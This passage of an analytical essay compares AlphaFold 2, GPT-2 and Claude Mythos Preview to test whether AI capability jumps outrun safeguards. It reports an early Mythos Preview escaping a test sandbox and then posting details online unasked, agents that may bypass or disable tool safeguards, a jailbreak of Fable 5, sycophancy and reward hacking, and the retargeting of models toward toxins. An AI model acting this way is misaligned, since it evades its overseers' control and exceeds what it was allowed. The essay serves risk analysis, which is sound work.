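Other powerful tools depend much less on AlphaFold 2. The genome model Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, not on protein structures. Researchers used it and its predecessor, Evo, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked in the laboratory. In another case, researchers changed a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidates. These were small molecules, so the model did not need to predict how a protein folds.

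Epoch AI's database gives a rough measure of how many biology models were built directly on AlphaFold 2. Of the 1,196 biology models it lists, developers made 253 by adapting an existing model, and only seven of those started from AlphaFold 2. The most common starting point was ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, with 58. The count understates AlphaFold 2's influence because it leaves out tools that learned from its predictions or use it to check designs. But the most widely used source of training data was the Protein Data Bank, on which DeepMind had also trained AlphaFold 2, so many later tools share a data source with AlphaFold 2 without being built on it.

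### The Global Risk Index

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to identify which biological tools deserve most concern. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes how they did it. They found 1,131 tools, most of them through a search of the scientific literature and the rest from experts and targeted searches. (Chan and colleagues put the number at 1,107.)

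The team judged that 367 of these might be at the frontier of the field, and chose 57 of them to cover a wide range of tasks, technical designs and possible misuses. The tools fell into eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and predicting the properties of pathogens. Because the team picked the 57 for their capability and variety, their scores cannot show what share of all biological tools is dangerous.

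The team gave each tool a single rating based on what a malicious user could do with it and how mature and available it was. It rated 13 tools red, meaning that it recommended action, and 15 amber, which called for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, several of the red tools have capabilities such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade the immune system.

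Eight of the 13 red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. This share does not show that developers were especially careless with dangerous tools, because availability was part of the rating, which made open tools more likely to be red. A better test is to compare openness with dangerous capabilities alone, and Chan and colleagues report that the team found no correlation between the two. Developers apparently released dangerous tools about as freely as other tools.

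The Index is less useful for deciding how much of this danger came from AlphaFold 2. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Index does not disclose which 57 tools the team assessed. This secrecy is understandable, since a list of the most dangerous tools would help people who want to misuse them, but it prevents outsiders from tracing the tools' origins.

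RAND's example of predicting mutations suggests that the connection is often weak. Models that focus on pathogens tend to learn from viral genetic sequences, and Epoch AI found 38 models trained on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. An accurate protein structure could help with such predictions, but it is not the main input.

A red rating is also a judgement about what a tool might make possible, and specialists disagree about how much that matters. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the literature and concluded that the biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk. Tools have improved since then, which is one reason RAND is turning the Index into an observatory that will assess new tools as they appear. RAND plans to publish summaries and give the details to trusted governments.

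### How few tools have safeguards

In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that fewer than 3% of more than 360 models in Epoch AI's database had any safeguards, such as removing dangerous sequences from the training data or controlling who could use the model. The most capable models, including AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards.

Bengio and colleagues report 3% for 375 models, but this figure probably comes from the same survey, so it should not count as separate confirmation. In Epoch AI's larger survey of models released since September 2024, the share was 3.2%, counting general-purpose language models. The two surveys differed in how models were selected, so the similar results do not prove that nothing changed.

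Some biological tools need no safeguards because they can do little harm, but the Index suggests that developers are not reliably identifying the tools that do need them. Existing safeguards can also be weak. Evo 2's developers left certain viruses out of its training data, but anyone who can download a model can try training it further. Other researchers trained the published model on 110 viruses that infect people, and Chan and colleagues report that the altered model gained a modest ability to spot coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

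### Whether AlphaFold 2 set a norm of openness

AlphaFold 2 may have contributed to this situation more by example than through its code, if it contributed at all. DeepMind gave the system away, its leaders won a Nobel Prize, and nobody reported any harm. A young researcher with a more dangerous tool could easily have concluded that responsible scientists publish everything. Some of the scientists who protested when DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 3's code presumably expected openness because of AlphaFold 2.

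The field's history suggests that the expectation of openness predates AlphaFold. CASP had long published its results, and the Protein Data Bank its structures. DeepMind departed from this practice when it kept the first AlphaFold's code private. With AlphaFold 2, it mostly adopted the habits of academic biology.

Releasing AlphaFold also did not commit DeepMind to releasing later systems the same way. Bengio and colleagues report that DeepMind restricts AlphaProteo to selected researchers, even though it is closely related to AlphaFold. A developer can therefore publish a tool that predicts protein structures, restrict one that designs proteins, and defend both decisions.

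Epoch AI's newer survey found that 58% of models came with the code needed to run them and 23% with their weights. Because it covers only models released since September 2024, it cannot show whether openness increased after AlphaFold 2. Figures from before and after 2021 would help to show how much AlphaFold 2 changed.

The older tradition probably better explains why so many tools are open. AlphaFold 2 may have strengthened it, particularly by making openness look safe for AI as well as for data. The idea that each tool can be judged separately is a weak defence of the present situation, because so few developers document any risk assessment. A shared standard would also be difficult to agree on because, as GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* explains, the developers are research groups scattered across many countries, while only a handful of companies make the leading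 language models.

### One fast user is enough

Slow adoption is reassuring about benefits and about harms that grow with the number of users, but much less so about a weapon, because a single user might be enough to cause the harm.

Suppose one user in 100,000 wants to cause harm. Among 1,000 early users, the chance that at least one is malicious is about 1%. The chance rises to about 47% among 63,000 users, which is the number of researchers who have used AlphaFold 2 as a method in directly linked papers. If malicious people adopted tools at the same rate as everyone else, slow diffusion would therefore leave some time to prepare.

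Harmful uses may arrive sooner than beneficial ones. A drug company has to persuade a regulator that its product is safe, and a hospital has to train its staff. An attacker needs no approval and can tolerate a tool that often fails. The researchers who turned a drug-discovery model towards toxic molecules had a list of them within hours, although making and delivering a poison would still have been a separate and difficult task. The Frontier Model Forum notes that AI agents could shorten the process by running several biological tools together.

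Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the AI model, and that biological risks are best addressed when someone tries to buy materials or order DNA. Such checks work whether or not an attacker uses AI, and they apply however quickly the attacker adopted it.

However, the checks have to be ready before an attacker is, and sequences designed with AI can already get past some of the checks that DNA suppliers use. The security non-profit NTI ran an exercise that imagined a pandemic started with the help of AI. It found that existing security arrangements were not equipped for such threats, but identified several points where governments or companies could intervene. Even if most users adopt the technology slowly, governments and companies have time to improve these defences only if no capable attacker moves faster.

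The delay before a tool's effects appear does not help a developer reconsider an open release because, as Zakaria notes, nobody can recall a tool once it is public. A developer that is holding a tool back for six months can still change its mind and publish it, but DeepMind could not withdraw AlphaFold 2 even if someone discovered a serious danger in it.

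## Whether a narrow scientific tool can stand for a general system

Premise 4 extends the argument to general systems, but almost all the evidence so far comes from AlphaFold 2 and related biology tools. How far that evidence applies to general systems depends on whether AlphaFold 2 resembles them in relevant ways.

### What makes a reference case fair

A reference case is fair if it shares the features that produce the outcome people want to predict. To estimate how likely a driver is to crash, an insurer looks at drivers in the same city, perhaps of the same age and with the same type of car, because all of these affect the risk of a crash.

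Counting similarities is not enough to justify an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example from Peter Achinstein. Being the same colour and being the same length follow the same logic: if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length do too, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans flock.

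Aristotle usually defended a comparison by naming a cause that the two things shared. He thought sweat and the sea were both salty because natural heating leaves an earthy residue. His chemistry was wrong, but he was right to look for a shared cause.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar test to forecasts about AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that how well past events predict a new one depends on how similar the processes behind them are. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to future ones, and past car accidents are a good enough guide for insurers. They think nothing in the past is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI to yield a probability, although earlier breakthroughs can still offer qualitative lessons.

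The choice of past cases can change an estimate by a factor of more than a thousand. Freitas-Groff (2023) used several sets of cases to estimate the chance that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) would cause human extinction by 2070. The results ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

AlphaFold 2 is good evidence that a company could release a powerful AI system on its own judgement, because that depended mainly on the law and the company. It is much weaker evidence about how often such releases cause harm, because that depends on what the system can do.

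### How AlphaFold 2 differs from a general system

The table compares AlphaFold 2 with a general model working as an *agent*, meaning it can plan, remember what it has done and carry out a series of steps with other software.

| Feature | AlphaFold 2 | General model working as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Predicts protein structures | Does many kinds of task, including some its developers did not train it for |
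| Ability to act | Returns a structure and does nothing further | Runs programs, searches the web and operates other tools |
| Skill the user needs | Enough biology to choose a protein and use the result | Often only the ability to describe a task |
| Distance from output to harm | Long, because someone still has to design, make and test something | Short for a fraudulent message, long for a biological weapon |
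| Ease of testing before release | High for accuracy, lower for what people might build with it | Low, because testers cannot list everything it might do |
| Aims that could go wrong | None | Goals that users supply, and possibly others that arise in training |

CASP could test almost everything AlphaFold 2 did, but no comparable contest could cover a general model, because the organisers would have to think of all its abilities first. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out that narrow AI can produce surprising results while staying within a predictable range of behaviour. A strong chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it only plays chess. By contrast, Aguirre notes, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and it turned out to have many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended.

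AlphaFold 2 has no aims in the sense that matters for safety. During training, DeepMind adjusted it until its predictions matched experimental structures. It can be badly wrong about a protein, but it does not pursue anything after it returns an answer, and it cannot resist correction.

### Misuse and misalignment need different tests

AlphaFold 2 can test whether institutions keep up with possible misuse. Whether a new system is a protein predictor or a general model, outsiders have to learn what it can do, and someone has to decide who may use it before everybody has a copy.

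AlphaFold was an easy test for institutions because it could do little harm, so their failures are more informative than success would have been. Government bodies were slow to work out how to assess AI's biosecurity risks. A general model has many more uses to check, so there is little reason to expect assessing one to be easier.

AlphaFold 2 cannot test whether alignment survives a jump in capability. Suppose hypothesis A is that developers' alignment methods keep working after a jump, and hypothesis B is that they fail half the time. A system with no aims has a 100% chance of showing no misaligned aims under either hypothesis:

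likelihood ratio = 100% ÷ 100% = 1

A likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the odds between A and B, however many tools like AlphaFold 2 are added as evidence.

DeepMind's success also isn't evidence that alignment is easy. According to Aguirre, aligning an AI system involves working out what people want, getting the system to act accordingly, and making it care about those wants instead of only behaving as if it did. DeepMind did not face these problems with AlphaFold 2, because experimental structures defined exactly what a good answer was. A general model that improves suddenly, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in 2026, is a much better test because it can act and pursue goals.

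### The case for treating narrow tools separately

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler questioned the common assumption that a very capable AI would be a single agent with its own long-term goals. He described a future of many separate AI services, each performing a limited task.

Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translator might need to know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry, but a translation system's task ends once it has turned one text into another. Even with vast knowledge, it would have no reason to plan for the future or acquire resources. Drexler concluded that intelligence alone does not make a system behave strategically, and that the danger comes from goals with no clear limit. He also thought that a stable product with one purpose was well suited to thorough testing before release.

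AlphaFold 2 fits this description almost perfectly, since it takes in a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts its structure. If Drexler is right, a much more accurate version would be no closer to having dangerous aims.

He also expected services to remove most of the reason for building riskier agents, because a large enough collection of services could do whatever a general agent could, including developing new services. This prediction has held up less well. By March 2025, Aguirre was reporting that AI companies were increasingly trying to build autonomous general agents. Drexler's model allows for stable agents with limited assignments, and many commercial agents still fit that description. But customers want an agent that can take a whole project from start to finish, and the freedom this requires makes the agent harder to control.

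Aguirre's classification uses three properties:

- **Autonomy** is how far a system acts without human direction.
- **Generality** is how wide a range of tasks it can do.
- **Intelligence** is how well it does them.

He worries least about systems with only one of these, such as a program that bids in auctions, a small language model or AlphaGo. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and he would prohibit systems that combine all three at a level above human experts. He lists AlphaFold as narrow AI, so it has only intelligence, and only about proteins.

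Both classifications mainly address whether people might lose control of an AI, and on that question they give good reasons to put AlphaFold 2 in a separate class. They help less with misuse, as both men recognise. Drexler warns that AI services could empower bad actors and writes that his approach draws attention to what people might choose to do with AI. Aguirre compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger to show that a tool with no intentions can still hurt someone.

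In *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of his book, Aguirre describes a malicious person who wants a chemical weapon. Today that person would have to find a team of chemists and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. A powerful tool that anyone could download and modify might make the team unnecessary, so Aguirre wants strict limits on what developers can release publicly. Treating narrow tools as a separate class is therefore no reason to exempt them from dual-use review.

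### A narrow tool with a harmful use

MegaSyn is a drug-discovery model whose developers reported in 2022 that they had got it to list toxic molecules. It looks much like AlphaFold 2 on Aguirre's three properties, since it is good at one kind of task, is not general and does not act by itself. The important difference is that AlphaFold 2 describes a protein the user has already chosen, whereas MegaSyn proposes molecules the user may never have thought of, so a malicious user would have one less step to complete.

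Making the molecule and testing whether it worked would still be difficult. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly points out that a model cannot establish that a molecule it proposes as a medicine is safe for people to take, which is why researchers run laboratory experiments and clinical trials.

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) still treats limits on access to drug-discovery models as justified, because the potential harm is so serious. A developer could offer such a model through an online service that blocks highly toxic results and records each user's requests. The blocking would hinder honest chemists, who study toxic molecules in order to avoid them. The paper suggests that other measures, such as controls on the materials needed to make a chemical agent, probably matter even more.

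Its other examples are image generators and language models that help with targeted phishing, so its case for restrictions does not depend on whether a model is narrow. Chan and colleagues take a similar approach within biology and want evaluations to focus on abilities linked to large-scale harm.

### A general model that did little harm

By contrast, GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019, could write passable text on almost any subject. It set records on seven of the eight language tasks OpenAI tested it on, without being tuned for any of them. OpenAI warned that people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. The company released a small version first and withheld the largest for nine months.

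OpenAI was trying to create a reference case. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if there were none, researchers had to generate their own. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that releasing GPT-2 in stages left time to study the risks and benefits of each version before releasing the next.

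OpenAI used the time for testing. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of text from the largest version at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, so releasing it would not add much. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but did not consider it accurate enough to use alone. When OpenAI released that model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

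Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, looked back at these fears five years later. Every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later. The effects had so far been less significant than he had expected. He thought OpenAI had gone wrong partly by imagining a malicious user as skilled and well funded as itself. Misuse became widespread only after the release of products that anyone could operate, such as ChatGPT.

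OpenAI had also partly misjudged what people would do. It had prepared for misleading political content from GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, but by March 2022 it was also dealing with problems that were less prominent in its forecasts, such as spam for dubious medical products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes fraudsters who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages to their victims. Political misuse occurred as well. Carrier Management (2026) reports that OpenAI also banned accounts connected with influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's first female prime minister.

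Aguirre's classification works well for GPT-2, which was general but not autonomous and, by later standards, not very capable. Its generality alone did not make it dangerous, and a drug-discovery model is not necessarily safe because it is narrow.

GPT-2 was also a poor guide to its successors, even though OpenAI built them largely by scaling up the same approach. A model's harmlessness is evidence mainly about other models that are about as capable and as easy to use. AlphaFold 2's record should therefore be used with caution when judging later tools that design proteins.

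GPT-2 and AlphaFold 2 are alike in one way, though, because neither developer could control the capability for long. Within months, other groups released models comparable to GPT-2, and David Baker's group did the same for AlphaFold 2 with RoseTTAFold. Clark suspects that OpenAI's caution encouraged some of the GPT-2 efforts, because people wanted to prove the company wrong. He also cites rough estimates that the cost of training such a model fell from about $50,000 in 2019 to about $250 in 2024. The similarity is more informative because the two systems have little in common technically. How long a developer keeps its lead apparently depends more on what competitors know and can afford than on whether the system is narrow.

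### The objection that no evidence would count

People who believe that sudden progress outruns safety can dismiss each harmless case as unrepresentative. They can say that AlphaFold 2 was too narrow and GPT-2 was too weak, and they might say that the next harmless system was lucky. If they dismiss every harmless case this way, nothing could count against their argument.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this objection to a related claim. They work at Mechanize, an AI company, and were replying to a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They write that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none that can be tested on earlier systems. They compare believing such a theory to suspecting that a colleague's homemade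 cookies are part of a plot to poison the office, which is possible but would be silly to believe without specific evidence.

The objection has some force against the lag argument too, and a little arithmetic shows why. Someone's present confidence in a claim should equal the average of what it would be after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely the outcomes are:

confidence now = (chance of harm × confidence after harm) + (chance of no harm × confidence after no harm)

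Suppose that in 2021 someone was 50% confident in premise 3, the claim that a capability which arrives before its safeguards is likely to do serious harm. They gave AlphaFold 2 a 1% chance of contributing to an attack, which would have raised their confidence to 90%. Their confidence after each possible outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability, has to average 50%, so a harmless outcome has to lower it to about 49.6%.

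They may fairly call this change tiny, but not zero. Suppose they had thought GPT-2 had a 30% chance of causing serious harm, and that such harm would have raised their confidence to 70%. The harmless outcome should then have lowered it to about 41%. A harmless case is therefore stronger evidence if people had good reason to expect harm. They have to record that expectation beforehand, because it is always tempting to say later that they were never very worried.

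The best answer to the objection is to agree on which cases count before anyone knows how they turn out. For premise 3, a case could count if it met four conditions:

1. The system was a jump, by a measure chosen beforehand.
2. Before its wide release, qualified people had evidence that it could give malicious users something important they lacked.
3. Anyone could use it for a fixed period, say three years, without safeguards suited to that danger.
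4. Serious harm would probably have become known.

If serious harm followed in such a case, it would support premise 3. If none followed, it would count against it. Applied to past cases, the conditions give mixed results:

| Case | Does it meet the conditions? | Effect on premise 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | No, because experts expected little added danger and misuse would be hard to notice | Almost none |
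| MegaSyn | No, because its developers' experiment showed what it could do, not what the public did with it | None |
| GPT-2 | Mostly, because OpenAI had named the harms beforehand and its partners had tested for some of them | Counts against |

Nobody chose these conditions in 2019, so the table only illustrates the method. Still, a defender of the argument should accept the result for GPT-2. They can't dismiss the model in hindsight as obviously too weak to matter, because that was not obvious to OpenAI when it withheld it. OpenAI warned of large-scale automated abuse, which people would probably have noticed, even if small-scale misuse would have been hard to detect.

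Other cases might support premise 3. Clark writes that abuse of synthetic images increased after easy-to-use generators such as Stable Diffusion appeared. If experts had documented that danger beforehand, and the abuse was serious enough, image generators would be evidence for the premise.

A single harmless case cannot refute a claim that harm is likely but not certain. If "likely" means a 60% chance of harm in each case, any one case has a 40% chance of being harmless. Five harmless cases in a row, if the cases were independent, would have a chance of 0.4⁵, or about 1%, and would make the claim hard to defend.

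Alignment has to be tested separately, on systems that can act and pursue goals. Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company released them, found problems and fixed them. They accept that *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear) and *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) are real problems. Independent testers could measure how often each occurs before and after an unusually large jump in capability, using equally demanding tests. If the rates stayed the same or fell, that would be evidence against the view that alignment cannot keep up with such jumps.

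Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a weak system cannot show what a much stronger one will do once it can resist correction. That may be true, but then misbehaviour in today's models is not much evidence for their view either, and they would have to defend it with theory alone.

### When a general model operates the narrow tool

The distinction between narrow tools and general systems is also becoming harder to apply, because general models can now operate narrow tools. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief explains that this changes the risks because many biological tools are difficult to use. A biologist may have to choose the right tool, type commands, prepare the data, write short programs and interpret technical results. AI agents can help with each step, and in evaluations cited in the brief, agents could already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level.

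An AI agent can lower the skill needed to use AlphaFold 2 without advancing biology or changing the tool's 2021 code. The table's row on users' skill therefore describes a person using AlphaFold 2 without an agent, and it becomes less accurate as agents improve.

The Forum also expects agents to help people who are already experts. An agent could repeatedly pass a design from one tool to another and use the results to improve it. A structure predictor would mostly serve as a check. The Forum is more concerned about tools that design or optimise biological molecules, and sets aside many purely analytical tools. Its brief is preliminary and relies heavily on expert opinion, so it shows that these risks are plausible but not how large they are.

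According to the brief, recent experiments suggest that an agent operating a narrow tool may ignore, bypass or disable the safeguards built into it. Agents might also help someone restore an ability that a developer had removed from a model, or reproduce a restricted tool from published papers. The Forum therefore suggests placing controls on the agent as well, such as extra authorisation and human review for risky work. Monitoring would have to cover the programs the agent runs and the data it opens, since its conversation with the user might look harmless.

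Drexler and Aguirre both foresaw such combinations and considered them a way to get general abilities safely. Drexler wrote that broadly capable systems would coordinate narrower ones, and Aguirre recommends building large systems from parts that people can monitor. This could work well as long as people supervise how the parts interact. But if an autonomous agent coordinates the parts, the combined system can act and pursue goals even if most of its parts are tools like AlphaFold 2 that cannot.

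Before releasing AlphaFold 2's code, DeepMind considered how the tool might combine with future technologies, but it could not test the tool with agents that did not yet exist. The Forum warns that some dangers may not appear when testers examine an agent and a tool separately. A finding that AlphaFold 2 is safe would therefore need rechecking whenever the agents that can operate it become much more capable.

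## A sudden jump in a general system: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that can act as an agent. The company withheld it from the public because it was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and working out how to exploit them. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this. The ability came with general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision.

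### How large the jump was

Security specialists distinguish finding a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could use, from developing an *exploit*, a working way to use it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* gives the model's success rate on expert-level tasks as 73%. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. A later version completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. No model had completed the second before. But the networks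 were small and undefended, and AISI had given the model initial access, so these results do not show that it could break into a well-protected company.

To see whether this broke a trend, AISI estimates the length of the longest tasks a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for them. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not say by how much, because Mythos Preview succeeded every time on AISI's six longest tasks. It also could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

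Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, and put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of trend. The newsletter article *How good is Mythos?* also pooled several evaluations but found a lead of less than a month. Its strongest evidence was the CyberGym test, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI considers CyberGym close to its ceiling because some of its questions are faulty, and a test near its ceiling cannot show a large lead. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore probably better, although its 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months.

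METR, a research non-profit, measures task length in a similar way, but on a broader range of software work and at a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, so the trend for a year later is

1 hour × 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10 hours

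METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026. It estimated a task length of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

| Measure | How far Mythos Preview was ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks | Substantially, but the tasks are too short to say how far |
| Epoch AI, mostly exploit development | About 7 months (3 to 13) |
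| *How good is Mythos?*, pooled cyber tests | Less than 1 month |
| METR, software tasks (calculated from the figures above) | About 2 months (from 1 month behind to 9 ahead) |

The model may therefore have been close to trend on general software work, and the trend itself looks fairly secure. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the exact task lengths were much less certain.

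By a similar calculation, AlphaFold 2 was between one and four years ahead of recent trends in its field. Mythos Preview was a smaller jump in calendar time, but its field was moving much faster. At AISI's February rate, 7 months of progress would nearly triple the length of the tasks a model could do.

A model can also cross a threshold while progress stays on trend. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps. If a model had a 90% chance of completing each step, independently of the others, it would finish the whole attack 3% of the time (0.9³²). At 98% a step, it would finish 52% of the time. Real steps are not independent, but the arithmetic helps explain how modest progress can turn a model that nearly always fails into one that often succeeds. Anthropic's results on the Firefox browser show a similar jump. Its previous flagship model produced two usable attacks from a set of vulnerabilities,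 and Mythos Preview produced 181. Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor fits exploit development rather well, though it fits protein prediction only loosely.

The evidence of a jump in finding vulnerabilities is weaker. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations and found that the count was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million of free use for this kind of work, so the rise may partly come from people searching harder. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

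### The first response, from April to early June

Anthropic gave defenders the model first. Under Project Glasswing, eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

Anthropic did not fully control the timing of Claude Mythos Preview's launch. In late March, security researchers found almost 3,000 unpublished files that the company had accidentally left open to the public, including a draft announcement of the model. Anthropic then brought the launch forward.

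Anthropic had briefed senior US officials before the announcement, though no law required it to. On 7 April itself, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to warn them. British financial regulators began urgent talks with the country's cyber security agency.

The US took eight weeks to issue a formal policy. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the signing, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, attributes the delay to fears that the order would make American AI less competitive.

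Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary scheme for sharing the most capable ones. Developers who joined could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence to release a model.

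### What the government restricted in June

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a licence requirement anyway. By then Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, and Claude Fable 5, a public version that it had blocked from cybersecurity tasks.

On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to "the Mythos or Fable models", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reposted Bloomberg report. The requirement also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic could not separate them from other users at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers.

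Lutnick's wording was broad enough to include Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) names only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and says access to all its other models would continue.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
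- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

Both were legally doubtful. Anthropic's customers send requests over the internet and never receive a copy of the model, and the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. One customer with employees in Canada sued, partly on the grounds that the department had exceeded its authority. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) also questioned the new use of export law in a letter on 18 June.

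The government did not explain its concern publicly. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. After reviewing a demonstration, Anthropic said the technique exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Outsiders could not check either side's account. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

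On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. The government had requested this limit but not ordered it, and OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. He cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks, DW reports. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

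### Harm since the announcement

Public accounts from the first few months describe no attack carried out with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's June review mentions none, and Anthropic said the same month that nobody had shown it a Fable 5 jailbreak that led to harm. Anthropic is also better able to notice misuse than DeepMind was with AlphaFold 2.

This quiet period is still a poor test of premise 3, that late safeguards are likely to lead to serious harm. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos from the start, so the public never had the model without safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a better test, since its cyber abilities are only somewhat weaker than those of Mythos and no catastrophe followed its release. But a few months is a short time, and GPT-5.5 had safeguards too.

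One incident during Anthropic's testing is relevant to a separate danger, misalignment. Digital Watch reports that researchers put an early version of Mythos Preview in an isolated computing environment and told it to try to escape and contact one of them, which it did. It then posted details of its escape on several obscure public websites without being asked.

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk of any model it had released. Both can be true, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. A single incident cannot show whether misbehaviour became more common with the jump in capability.

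AI agents have also been involved in at least one hacking incident outside a test. METR investigated how agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in that incident, which involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The incident has no known connection with Mythos Preview.

### How the case compares with AlphaFold 2

| | AlphaFold 2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
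| Warning time | Two years from the first AlphaFold | Several months of steep progress, and a leak shortly before the launch |
| Review before release | DeepMind's staff and experts it chose | Anthropic's staff, with METR testing an early version and officials receiving briefings |
| Who could refuse | Nobody outside DeepMind | Nobody clearly could in April, but the Commerce Department claimed that power over its successors in June |
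| Reversibility | None, because anyone could keep a copy of the code | High, because Anthropic can switch off access |

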